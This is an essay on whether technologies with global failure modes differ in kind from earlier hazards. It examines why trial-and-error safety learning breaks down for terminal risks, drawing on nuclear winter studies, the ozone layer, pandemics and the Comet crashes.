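# Whether technologies with global failure modes differ in kind from earlier hazards

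## What a global failure mode is, and what a difference in kind would mean

A technology has a global failure mode if it can go wrong in a way that harms people in every part of the world, whether or not they use it. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Engineered organisms, artificial intelligence and deliberate intervention in the climate are newer candidates. Older dangerous technologies, such as steam boilers, dams and aircraft, became safer largely because they failed often enough, and on a small enough scale, for engineers to study the failures and change the designs. The German physicist Wolf Häfele claimed in the 1970s that engineers could no longer rely on learning this way with nuclear power. Others think the engineering task is the same but the stakes are higher, so it requires more testing and wider safety margins.

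The two views lead to different policies. If the older methods still work, governments mainly need larger budgets and more patience, but if they stop working, governments need another basis for deciding whether to build the technology at all. Part of the disagreement comes from people using words such as "risk" and "failure" loosely.

### Hazard, risk and failure mode

In its standard vocabulary, the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Its technological examples include dam failures, factory explosions and nuclear radiation. The definition excludes armed conflict, so a comparison of reactors with nuclear weapons needs a wider one that includes war.

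Risk is the harm a hazard may do over some period, weighted by how likely that harm is. Under UNDRR's *Definition*, disaster risk depends on the hazard, exposure (who and what is within reach), vulnerability (how easily they come to harm) and capacity (what people can do about it). The steam in a pressure cooker is equally hot whether the kitchen is empty or full, but the risk of a burn this year depends on how often the family uses the cooker, whether a toddler plays beside the stove and whether anyone knows how to let the pressure out.

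A failure mode is a particular way in which a system can go wrong. The term comes from reliability engineering, where the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) distinguishes it from the cause of a failure and from its effects. If dried starch makes a pressure cooker's safety valve stick shut and the lid flies off, the starch is the cause, the stuck valve is the failure mode, and the flying lid is the effect. Under the standard, engineers trace effects from the part to the assembly around it and then to the whole system. For a global failure mode, they have to trace effects beyond the machine and its owners, because the harm can spread to people everywhere, even if the first part to fail is small.

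### How far, how badly, how likely, and whether it can be undone

Four grades of reach are enough for most purposes.

| Grade | How far the harm can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The users, or people near the site | A dam failure |
| Cross-border | Several countries, with most of the world untouched | Fallout from a reactor accident |
| Global | Every part of the world | Thinning of the ozone layer |
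| Terminal | Everyone, with no recovery and no second try | An all-out nuclear war, on the worst estimates |

Cross-border harm gets its own grade because a government's inspectors have no authority over a plant in a neighbouring country. The terminal grade takes its name from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which sorted risks by scope (how many people), intensity (how badly each of them suffers) and probability. The paper called an intensity "endurable" if the victims could recover or cope, and "terminal" if it destroyed or permanently crippled them. In this scheme a genocide is local and terminal, while ozone thinning is global and endurable. The table uses "terminal" only for humankind as a whole, the case for which Bostrom coined the term "existential risk". His later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) used finer scales, with scope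 running from one person to nearly all future generations and severity from imperceptible to crushing.

Reach, severity, probability and reversibility can combine in almost any way. The 1984 pesticide leak at Bhopal, India, was a local disaster, yet it killed several thousand people and injured nearly two hundred thousand, according to Morone and Woodhouse's *Averting Catastrophe* (1988). A worldwide recession affects far more people, but it harms most of them much less and eventually ends. A poisoned aquifer may affect only one district and still take centuries to clear. Car crashes happen daily, while an asteroid impact large enough to end the human species is extremely rare. The terminal grade is the exception, because it includes only failures that are both global and irreversible, though they can have any probability. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so Bostrom's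 later paper treats the probability as the degree of belief that a reasonable observer should hold on the available evidence.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom sets the bar for this scheme's top grade needlessly high and relegates planetary-scale violence to a lesser category. Bostrom's 2002 paper does say that an endurable risk may be neither acceptable nor minor, but a reader who takes the grades as a ranking of what deserves attention could easily forget this. Whatever one's moral priorities, the line between endurable and terminal risks is also useful for identifying which failures would leave nobody to learn from them.

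### Accident, misuse and deliberate use

An accident is harm that nobody intended. Misuse is use by a person or for a purpose that the people responsible for the technology have not authorised. (Engineers often mean something narrower. IISE's *Z94.16*, a glossary of quality and reliability terms, defines a misuse failure as one caused by stressing an item beyond its stated capabilities.) In deliberate use, the people in charge use the technology for its purpose and intend the harm.

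Nuclear war can begin in any of three ways. A warning system can report an attack that isn't happening, and a government can respond with real missiles. An officer or an intruder could launch a weapon without orders. A head of government can order a first strike, in which case every component may work as designed. Better sensors reduce the danger of a false alarm, and locks on the warheads reduce the danger from a rogue officer, but neither does much to prevent a first strike ordered by a head of government.

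Accidents and deliberate choices can overlap. Bostrom points out that large arsenals on hair-trigger alert create a significant risk of accidental war, and that a state may even make its own controls risky on purpose, to frighten an opponent with a threat that leaves something to chance. A war that started this way would be an accident, but someone would have chosen the conditions for it, and an analysis that counts only technical failures would miss that choice.

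### Learning by trial and error

Trial and error, as a safety method, is a loop. Take the pressure cooker again:

1. Use: a manufacturer sells the cooker and people cook with it.
2. Failure: a valve sticks and a lid flies off.
3. Detection: an injured customer complains, and the complaint gets to someone who can act on it.
4. Diagnosis: an engineer takes the cooker apart and finds starch in the valve.
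5. Correction: the manufacturer widens the valve, or adds another, and checks that the change works.
6. Renewed use: the new model goes on sale, and its remaining faults start the next round.

Morone and Woodhouse report that social scientists who study decisions generally agree that complex problems require this method, because so much is uncertain at the outset that some errors are bound to occur, however good the planning. But the loop depends on every one of its steps. It stalls at detection if it contains what the Department of Defense standard calls an "undetectable failure", a failure mode that gives the operator no sign of itself. Delay also does damage. According to Morone and Woodhouse, persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and lead and asbestos took longer still. American industry was also using more than sixty thousand chemicals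 when they wrote, far too many for regulators to watch each one closely.

When the loop does work, the accident rate tends to fall along a learning curve, which has a simple standard form:

rate = r1 × N^(-b)

Here N is cumulative experience, measured in hours of testing, flights or reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). The constant r1 is the rate when N equals 1, and b is the speed of learning. If b is zero, the rate does not change with experience. Taking logarithms gives log(rate) = log(r1) − b × log(N), so the curve becomes a straight line with a slope of −b on log-log paper, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. *Reliability Growth* describes the Duane model, a version that engineers use on prototypes. At each failure they divide the total number of failures so far by the total test time, plot the result against that time on log-log paper and fit a line. They use the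 line to estimate how much more testing a target failure rate will take.

Suppose the accident rate falls by 20% each time experience, N, doubles. Doubling N multiplies the rate by 2^(-b), so 2^(-b) = 0.8, and b = −log(0.8)/log(2), or about 0.32. If the rate is 10 accidents per thousand machine-years at 1,000 machine-years of experience, it falls to 8 at 2,000, 6.4 at 4,000 and about 5.1 at 8,000. After ten doublings, at just over a million machine-years, it is about 1.1.

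That is a large improvement, but many accidents happen along the way. They add up to roughly 1,600 by the tenth doubling. For any b below 1, the total keeps rising without limit, although each further accident takes longer to happen. A society can bear this many pressure cooker accidents, however unhappily. Whether it can bear the accidents of another technology depends on how much harm a single one does.

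### Degree and kind

In *Intellect*, a reprinted chapter on human and animal minds, the philosopher Mortimer Adler (2020) usefully distinguishes differences in degree from differences in kind. Two things differ in degree when they share a property but one has more of it, as with a long runway and a short one. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none.

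Taken alone, this standard is too easy to meet. Judith Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a paper on Adler's earlier book about the same question, remarked that by this standard a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Every physical object would also differ in kind from every other, if only because no two occupy the same place at the same time. She proposed restricting which properties count. For hazards, the relevant property is whether a given safety method works. A hazard differs in kind from smaller hazards if a method that works for them fails for it in principle, so that no amount of money, time or care would make the method work. If the method still works but costs more or takes longer, the difference is one of degree.

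A gunpowder maker can protect the neighbours by building the mill some way from their houses. A more powerful explosive needs a wider empty zone, which takes more land but involves no new idea, so the difference is one of degree. Once the zone's radius reaches about 20,000 kilometres, half the circumference of the Earth, it covers the whole planet and distance no longer works as a safety method, even though only the size of the zone has changed.

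Adler calls a difference in kind "superficial" when an underlying difference in degree produces it, and "radical" when no such difference explains it. Ice, water and steam differ in kind only superficially, because the motion of the same molecules accounts for all three. In Adler's fuller formula, which Economos quotes, one thing lies above and the other below "a critical threshold in a continuum of degrees". The word "superficial" is a little misleading outside metaphysics, because a superficial difference can still matter in practice. Someone choosing a safety method needs to know which side of the threshold a hazard is on, but can leave open whether the difference is radical.

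Methods of managing hazards fail at different thresholds. Distance stops protecting people once the harm is global, even if everyone survives it. Trial and error might still work after a global but endurable failure, because people would remain to detect, diagnose and correct the fault, though the losses would be dreadful. It can't work after a terminal failure, and Bostrom accordingly calls the reactive approach "unworkable" for existential risks. Whether such a loss also differs in value from a very large one is a separate question, that of ruin. Whether a technology differs in kind therefore depends on which method and which failure one has in mind.

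Economos raised a further doubt, that differences in kind may depend on the model one uses. Temperature is a property of a body of gas and has no meaning for a single molecule, so whether the two "differ in kind" depends partly on how physicists define temperature. Claims that a safety method fails have the same problem, so they need to specify whether they concern the parts or the whole. Engineers can learn by trial and error about a missile's switches and valves, thousands of which fail harmlessly on test benches, but nobody can learn that way about a full-scale nuclear war.

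### The reactor and the bomb

Nuclear technology has a threshold of this sort in its physics. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split further nuclei. This chain reaction drives both reactors and bombs. Its growth depends on the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At 0.99 the reaction shrinks to about a twenty-thousandth of its starting level in a thousand generations, and at 1.01 it grows about twenty-thousandfold. Operators can hold a steadily running reactor at 1 because a small share of the neutrons, under 1%, emerges seconds late from the fragments of split nuclei. Nave explains in *Water as Moderator* that a power reactor sustains its reaction only with the help of these delayed neutrons, so its power changes slowly enough for control rods to govern it. A bomb needs "prompt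 criticality", in which the immediate neutrons are enough to sustain the reaction by themselves and it multiplies far too fast to control.

A power reactor can't explode like a nuclear bomb because its fuel is too dilute and it isn't built to hold that fuel together. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is a Chain Reaction?*, uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, 5% of power-reactor fuel and 90% of weapons-grade uranium. Reactor fuel needs a moderator, such as water or graphite, to slow the neutrons down, which makes each generation of the chain reaction take longer. A bomb also has to force its material together very quickly and hold it there for an instant. A reactor has no means of doing this, and if its power runs away, the heat scatters the fuel and stops the reaction after a tiny fraction of the fuel has split. In *Trick Question* (2023), the Arizona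 chapter of the advocacy group Physicians for Social Responsibility accepts that reactors can't produce nuclear explosions, but adds that they can explode when water flashes into steam. Such an explosion can break a reactor open and send radioactive material across borders, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986.

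## Which hazards have been able to reach the whole planet

Diseases crossed continents centuries before fallout from Chernobyl travelled long distances. By 1945, at least one disease had reached the whole planet, and coal smoke had begun to change the whole atmosphere. These hazards already had the global reach that people often point to when they regard nuclear weapons or engineered organisms as a new kind of danger.

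### Plague, conquest and influenza

The Black Death spread along the trade routes of Asia, the Middle East, North Africa and Europe, mostly between 1346 and 1353. Historians commonly estimate that it killed between a third and a half of all Europeans, but the figures for other regions are much less certain. Doctors could not cure it. Each outbreak died down as the plague bacterium ran short of people and animals to infect, and new outbreaks followed for centuries. Towns could do little for one another except keep travellers out, and by 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, made arrivals wait in isolation. The people of the Americas and Australia escaped because no ships linked them with infected ports, which also meant that they did not know about the plague and could not send help.

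European ships ended the isolation of the Americas after 1492, bringing smallpox, measles and other infections to people who had no immunity to them. The same later happened in Australia and the Pacific. Estimates of the American population before contact differ several-fold, so the death toll is uncertain, but many historians think the population fell by around 90% over a century or more, which would mean tens of millions of deaths. War, forced labour and hunger also killed people, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects from those of disease. The epidemics eased as survivors acquired immunity. Smallpox vaccine came only after 1800, when a Spanish expedition carried it across the Atlantic. Many outsiders were immune and could have helped the sick, but most of those who came intended to conquer.

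The influenza of 1918 reached almost every inhabited region within about a year. *Planet in Peril* (Bess, 2022) puts the deaths at 50 million, far more than in the First World War, though other estimates run from under 20 million to 100 million. Fifty million deaths would be just under 3% of the roughly 1.8 billion people then alive. The pandemic faded when few people were left whom the virus could easily infect. Countries could get little outside help because nearly all of them had epidemics at the same time. Isolation still worked where a government could enforce it. Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people after one ship from New Zealand brought the virus, while American Samoa, a short voyage away, quarantined ships' passengers ashore and had no deaths.

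Steamships and troop movements quickly spread the 1918 influenza virus around the world, decades before the atomic bomb. But the virus arose naturally, so nobody could have decided against building it. Any claim that global reach is new must therefore be limited to technologies whose own failure can harm the whole world.

### Disasters that run out of fuel

Industrial accidents before 1945, and most since, were inherently limited in reach. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. When the Banqiao dam and dozens of others failed during a typhoon in China in August 1975, the floods killed at least 26,000 people, and some estimates that include famine and disease go as high as 240,000. The Bhopal gas leak killed several thousand.

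Each disaster stopped because its source ran out. A boiler can release only the energy in its steam, a dam only the water behind it, and a chemical tank only its contents, which the air then dilutes. The rest of the world was undamaged, so rescuers, doctors and engineers could come from the next town or another country, though they sometimes came late or, as at Bhopal, didn't know how to treat the victims.

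Contamination from Chernobyl spread much further. A flawed design and a badly run test destroyed the reactor on 26 April 1986. Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away, detected the contamination before the Soviet government announced the accident. International agencies classed more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe, mostly in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, as contaminated with caesium-137. Rain deposited enough of it on British hills that the government restricted sheep sales on some farms until 2012. Instruments could detect traces across the whole northern hemisphere.

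However, a detectable trace can be far too small to cause serious harm. The southern hemisphere received almost no fallout, and people in most northern countries received radiation doses far below their yearly dose from natural sources. Chernobyl belongs in the cross-border grade, and other countries were able to send doctors, equipment and money.

### Nuclear war, soot and famine

A bomb of the size used at Hiroshima destroys much of a city, but a nuclear war could harm people on every continent, mainly through soot. Burning cities could create firestorms, whose rising hot air would lift soot high into the atmosphere. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. If soot reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, it can stay for years, because no rain falls there and sunlight warms the soot and lifts it higher. The ground below becomes darker, colder and drier,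 which scientists in the early 1980s called "nuclear winter".

The most detailed famine estimates come from a 2022 study led from Rutgers University. The researchers assumed a week-long war in May and ran a climate model with different amounts of soot, measured in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. They then fed the results into models of wheat, maize, rice, soybeans and ocean fish.

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
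|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The three smaller cases in the table are wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest is a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with attacks on China as well. Crop calories fall by 7% over the first five years in the smallest case and by about 90% in the third and fourth years of the largest.

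The last column depends heavily on what survivors and their governments do. The modellers assumed that all international trade in food stops and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. They also assumed that each country gives as many people as possible a survival ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day and the rest get nothing. If instead households wasted no food, people ate all the livestock feed and food was shared evenly across the world, there would be enough for everyone even at 47 Tg. So the same climate could produce 2.5 billion deaths or, in principle, no famine. Governments fighting or recovering from a nuclear war seem unlikely to share food that well.

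Even the 150 Tg case would not cause human extinction by itself. The study used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, so roughly a billion people would still have food. Australia and New Zealand would be among the least affected countries. Extinction would require further steps that the famine models do not include, such as a collapse from which the survivors never recovered.

In a simulation of a large nuclear war reported by *Eos*, an earth science magazine, temperatures approach 10°C below normal after two or three years, sunlight at the surface falls by about 75% and rainfall falls by about 58%. In a Penn State crop model, global maize yields fall by up to 80% after such a war, according to Firstpost. Soot also destroys ozone, which lets more ultraviolet light reach the surface, and *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) used earlier simulations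 to estimate the resulting deaths from skin cancer. It estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 Tg of soot would cause thousands of extra deaths in the United States, China and Russia, although none of them had fought in it. The deaths would continue for a century because the exposure raises a person's risk for life. Ultraviolet damage to crops seems to matter mainly in the most severe wars, according to Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*.

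In *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, Ranjithkumar and colleagues modelled a nuclear war on the border of Ukraine and Russia, again with 5 Tg of soot. In their model, the northern hemisphere cools by about 1°C in the first year and Russia by up to 5°C. Piacente (2026) reported in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* that the disruption lasts about six years and that around 40% of the long-lived radioactive material falls in the southern hemisphere. The spread of fallout also depends on the soot, because the radioactive particles travel with it.

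### The doubt about the soot

All these results assume that soot is already high in the atmosphere. The main dispute is whether it would get there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compared two groups' conflicting findings about such a war. Mills and colleagues, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research and two universities, found a global nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, found much smaller effects.

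The groups disagree much more about the fires than about the climate. The Los Alamos fire simulation produced about 3.7 Tg of soot from a hundred 15-kiloton bombs, compared with the 5 Tg that others had assumed. Most of that soot stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. When the Los Alamos group put 5 Tg directly into the upper troposphere, just under the stratosphere, their climate model produced cooling similar to the earlier predictions. Critics replied that the group had simulated a lightly built part of Atlanta, which has less to burn than the centre of a South Asian city.

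Wildfires provide a partial test of the nuclear winter models. Large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight lifted it further and winds carried it round the world, as the models predict. But those fires put up at most about 0.02 Tg of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table, and they don't show how much a burning city would send up.

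The supplement to *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* estimates that the border region holds 210 to 450 million tonnes of combustible material, so 5 Tg of soot would equal 1.1% to 2.4% of that mass. Since fires turn only a few per cent of their fuel into soot, a war would have to burn a large part of the region's stock and send most of the soot upwards. That seems a demanding assumption for a hundred small bombs. The 5 Tg figure is better understood as a standard input for comparing models.

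*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by Congress, set out four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It criticised older studies for assuming that states would use their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. The 150 Tg famine case uses more than twice as many weapons as the report's largest scenario. Using fewer weapons might not reduce the harm in proportion, though, because the report noted that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in how people would respond.

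The committee ran no models of its own and was not asked to consider radioactive fallout, so its caution is not evidence that the effects would be small. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) explains that most of the studies the committee reviewed agree that a lot of soot at high altitude would cause serious cooling. Ross also points out that the researchers who find severe effects mostly work at universities and civilian agencies, while those who doubt them mostly work at nuclear weapons laboratories. The laboratories have an interest in a strategy that nuclear winter would undermine, since a country that struck first might starve along with its victims. That interest is a good reason to want outside checks on their fire models, but it does not show where the models go wrong. Better data would help more, such as *COMBUST* (2025), which maps the burnable mass of buildings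 across the United States. A United Nations panel also expects to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

Estimates of deaths in a nuclear war run from none to the whole population of the Earth, according to the abstract for a Stanford lecture this month by Brian Toon, one of the scientists who developed the theory of nuclear winter (CISAC, *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, 2026). Soot is only one way such a war could cause global harm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited war could set off failures in food, trade and finance far from the fighting. A large war therefore looks likely to cause global harm even if the Los Alamos group is right about the fires, but global famine on the scale shown in the table could follow only if the group is wrong.

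### CFCs and fossil fuels

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) have already caused a global failure. Chemists developed them as refrigerants in 1928, and they seemed safer than the gases they replaced because they don't burn and are much less poisonous. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, foams and air conditioners. The chemical stability that keeps CFCs from burning also lets them survive for decades, long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the surface from that light.

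In 1974, 46 years after chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were invented, two scientists warned that the chemicals could deplete the ozone layer (Morone and Woodhouse). In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, known as the "ozone hole". A NASA satellite had also recorded low values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. Governments recognised ozone loss as a global problem in the Vienna Convention that same year (World Meteorological Organization, 2025). On 16 September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, and every country has since ratified it.

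The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the old chemicals are still in the air. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 for the Arctic and 2066 for the Antarctic. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. Leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials, along with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* lists the next full assessment as due at the end of 2026.

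The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, mainly because the ring of polar winds that isolates Antarctic air was unusually strong that year. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000, ABC Audio reported.

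Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete ozone but can trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too (Wang, 2026, *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, Xinhua). Trial and error has therefore worked on the global failure caused by CFCs, partly because the damage built up slowly.

Fossil fuels are harder to describe as a failure, because a coal furnace emits carbon dioxide even when it works as designed. The harm comes only from the combined emissions of billions of engines and furnaces over about two centuries. In the mid-1980s, *Managing Technological Hazards* estimated that fossil fuels emitted about 10% as much carbon dioxide each year as plants took up in photosynthesis. Plants and soils release most of what plants take up, but much of the carbon dioxide from fuel accumulates in the air. The paper also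 concluded that US institutions for controlling domestic hazards had so far proved inadequate for global ones.

Everyone is exposed to global warming, including people who have burned hardly any fuel. Cutting emissions slows warming but does not remove the carbon dioxide already in the air, much of which will stay for centuries. Sea-level rise and extinctions will last longer still. Parts of the world remain habitable even in the most pessimistic scenarios of the UN's climate panel, so most scientists treat climate change as a severe global harm, but few expect it to end humanity.

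### The cases side by side

| Hazard | Reach | Speed | Reversibility | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | Cross-border, over three continents | About seven years | Populations recovered over a century or more | People near trade routes |
| Epidemics after 1492 | The Americas, then Australia and the Pacific | Centuries | Partial, and some peoples disappeared | Peoples without immunity |
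| 1918 influenza | Global | About a year | Populations recovered within years | Nearly everyone |
| Boilers, dams, Bhopal | Local | Seconds to days | Towns can rebuild | Workers, passengers, neighbours |
| Chernobyl | Cross-border | Days | Decades for the worst land | Emergency workers, then people under the fallout |
| CFCs | Global | Decades | Recovery by about 2040 to the 2070s | Everyone |
| Fossil fuels | Global | Decades to centuries | Very slow, with some permanent losses | Everyone, above all the poor and people on low coasts |
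| Nuclear war | Global on most civilian models | Hours for the blasts, weeks for the soot | About a decade for the climate, unknown for societies | Target cities, then anyone who relies on harvests or trade |

Influenza and coal had both caused harm on a global scale before 1945, though people hadn't noticed the harm from coal. Nuclear war stands out for its speed and for how few people could start it. A government could stop making CFCs after seeing the damage, but by the time a nuclear war caused harvests to fail, it would be too late to recall the missiles.

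### Is exponential growth the mark of a dangerous technology?

Bess instead distinguishes technologies by their potential for uncontrolled exponential growth, which he argues fossil fuels, nuclear technology, synthetic biology and advanced AI share and conventional technologies lack. He considers this potential the root of the danger. A thermostat runs by itself but doesn't multiply, and bacteria in a dish multiply only until they use up the food people supply. The 1918 influenza virus both multiplied and spread without human direction.

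This idea is attractive because it explains how a small event can cause a large disaster. The amount of gas in the tank limits the harm a poison gas leak can do, but a few escaped microbes could multiply as far as their surroundings allow. If the number of cases started at one and doubled 31 times, it would exceed the number of people alive in 1918.

The 1918 virus also exposes a weakness in the criterion. Nothing in the real world grows exponentially for long, and a standard equation for growth with a limit is

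dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of infections or organisms so far, r is the growth rate when N is small, and K is the maximum N can reach. Growth is almost exponential at first and stops as N approaches K. The rate r determines how much time people have to react, while K determines how far the harm reaches, so two processes with the same r can differ greatly in reach. For bacteria in a dish, the food in the dish limits K, while for influenza K was most of the people whom ships and trains connected.

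Nuclear weapons fit the criterion only partly. A chain reaction grows from a single fission to the splitting of roughly half a kilogram of uranium in about eighty doublings, but it can't spread beyond the bomb's own fuel, which the explosion soon blows apart. This exponential growth explains how one bomb destroys a city, but people would have to build and launch hundreds of bombs to destroy hundreds of cities. Soot might carry the harm further, but it does not multiply.

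CFCs are harder to fit to Bess's criterion, because they did global damage without copying themselves. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, but it doesn't multiply. CFCs reached the whole planet because they last for decades and the atmosphere mixes within a few years. A defender of Bess could answer that CFC production grew rapidly until the 1970s. Bess does count fossil fuels on similar grounds, noting that world energy use rose by as much between 2000 and 2010 as between 1910 and 1960. But if growing sales are enough, the harmless thermostat qualifies too. Bess's criterion is a poor test for global reach, and is most useful as a warning about how little time there may be to respond.

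### How politics made some things "nuclear"

In *Being Nuclear* (2012), a study of uranium mining in Africa, the historian Gabrielle Hecht argues that nuclear technology's exceptional status comes from the political choices of governments, companies and campaigners as well as from physics. Supporters who promised a new age and opponents who warned of a unique threat both had reasons to treat the technology as unlike any other. Hecht calls the status of counting as nuclear "nuclearity" and shows that officials granted or withheld it to suit their purposes.

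Uranium mines are her main example. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards rules of the 1960s did not count mines and ore-processing plants as principal nuclear facilities, which made the ore easier to trade. In 1995 the US Office of Technology Assessment listed no nuclear activities in Niger, Gabon or Namibia, although all three countries mined uranium. The classification also affected workers' health, because where officials treated a uranium mine as an ordinary mine, miners could breathe radon, a radioactive gas, for years without the monitoring that a reactor worker would expect.

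Hecht's evidence is a good reason not to infer a difference in kind from the special agencies and treaties for nuclear technology, since politics helped to create them. But what officials call a facility does not affect how many neutrons each fission releases, how high soot rises or how many years it stays there. We also can't infer much about reach from the label "nuclear", since it covers both radon in a mine shaft and a war that might starve people on other continents.

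## The argument that global failures rule out learning by trial and error

Several writers besides Häfele think that trial and error can't make a technology safe if its failure could harm everyone. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous technologies have become safe largely through their failures.
2. People can learn from failures only if the failures are bounded, survivable, soon noticed and correctable.
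3. Technologies with global failure modes can fail in ways that lack some of these properties.
4. These technologies therefore need another safety method, one that does not wait for failures.

The physicist Max Tegmark gives a short version of this argument in *Life 3.0* (2017). People made many mistakes with fire before they invented the fire extinguisher, and many with cars before they invented the seat belt. Tegmark thinks learning from mistakes was good enough for fire and cars, but that people need to prevent even the first accident with nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and very capable AI. Bostrom's 2002 paper says this would require governments to foresee new kinds of threat, act decisively before anyone suffered harm, and accept the economic costs and moral drawbacks of doing so. He doubts that people are well prepared for this, because their instincts and institutions developed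 in response to dangers such as wild animals, epidemics and wars, which always left survivors.

### How much the premises establish

Aviation supports the first premise well. The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner, and two of them broke up in the air in January and April 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators recovered much of the first aircraft from the sea off Elba. They put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal tore. Repeated pressurisation had cracked the cabins far sooner than the designers expected, so manufacturers built later jets differently.

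However, people can learn about hazards without waiting for failures. In the mid-1970s, before any accident had happened, biologists restricted their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Morone and Woodhouse reported in 1988 that thousands of these experiments had caused no known health problems. That record can't show whether the precautions worked or the danger was small to begin with. The first premise fairly summarizes how most older technologies became safe, but it does not rule out a technology becoming safe in another way.

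The second premise lists four conditions, and they are not equally important. The Comet crashes met all of them. If a failure is unbounded, more people die, but survivors can still learn from it. Harm that people notice late grows in the meantime, as the damage from CFCs did, but governments still phased them out. "Correctable" can mean that people can repair the harm or that they can change the design. Even when the harm is irreparable, as when a pesticide drives a species extinct, people can stop using the pesticide. Only a failure that nobody survives makes learning impossible, so the argument establishes a difference in kind only for such failures.

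The third premise is only that such technologies *can* fail in these ways. Most failures in a reactor, a laboratory or a computer program are small. The conclusion therefore applies to particular failure modes, and engineers can still learn about the others by trial and error.

### Häfele's version

Häfele had led West Germany's programme to develop fast breeder reactors, and he supported nuclear power. He wanted to understand why public arguments about reactor safety never seemed to reach a conclusion. In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, Häfele (1973) argued that this was because experiments cannot settle part of the question.

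Häfele began with the fact that engineers can estimate how often a safety device will fail and add a second device in case it does. If each device fails once in a thousand demands, and they fail independently, both will fail together once in a million. By adding more layers, engineers can make the probability of an accident as small as they like, but never zero, so some "residual risk" always remains. Häfele had in mind failure rates between one in a thousand and one in ten million per year.

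Häfele traced this remainder to the difference between laws of nature and initial conditions. Newton's laws apply to every falling apple because they leave out the details of any particular one. To predict how one apple will fall, someone has to measure its position and velocity at a given moment. Engineers understand the laws that govern a control rod very well, but they can't measure the exact state of every weld, bearing and valve in a plant, and an accident may depend on one of those details. Research can in principle eliminate ignorance of the laws, but it can only reduce ignorance of the conditions.

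Trial and error is the traditional way to find out which of these unmeasured details matter. Häfele thought it obvious that nobody could accept learning about severe reactor accidents this way.

Reactor engineers instead test the pressure vessel, the pumps and the control rods separately, and then work out how the whole plant will behave. But this calculation relies on prior assumptions about how the parts affect one another. Combining the parts also creates conditions that were absent from the separate tests.

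The Comet shows that a test can mislead even when it covers only one part. A cabin section that De Havilland tested survived at least 16,000 cycles of pressure, yet the first aircraft to break up had made fewer than 1,300 pressurised flights. Engineers had earlier subjected the test section to unusually high pressure for another purpose, which strengthened the metal around the windows. The same laws of metal fatigue applied to both cabins, but this earlier treatment made the test section last longer.

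Engineers can test larger and larger units so that fewer interactions go unexamined, but Häfele thought that the more a test includes the peculiarities of one installation, the less its result reveals about any other. In the extreme case, a full-scale test shows only that one device worked in one place at one time. Häfele called such tests "happenings". He recalled a debate about the Borax experiments, in which American engineers deliberately made small reactors run out of control. Critics had objected that almost nothing general would follow from such a test, and Häfele thought that only extensive instruments to record the particular conditions could justify its cost.

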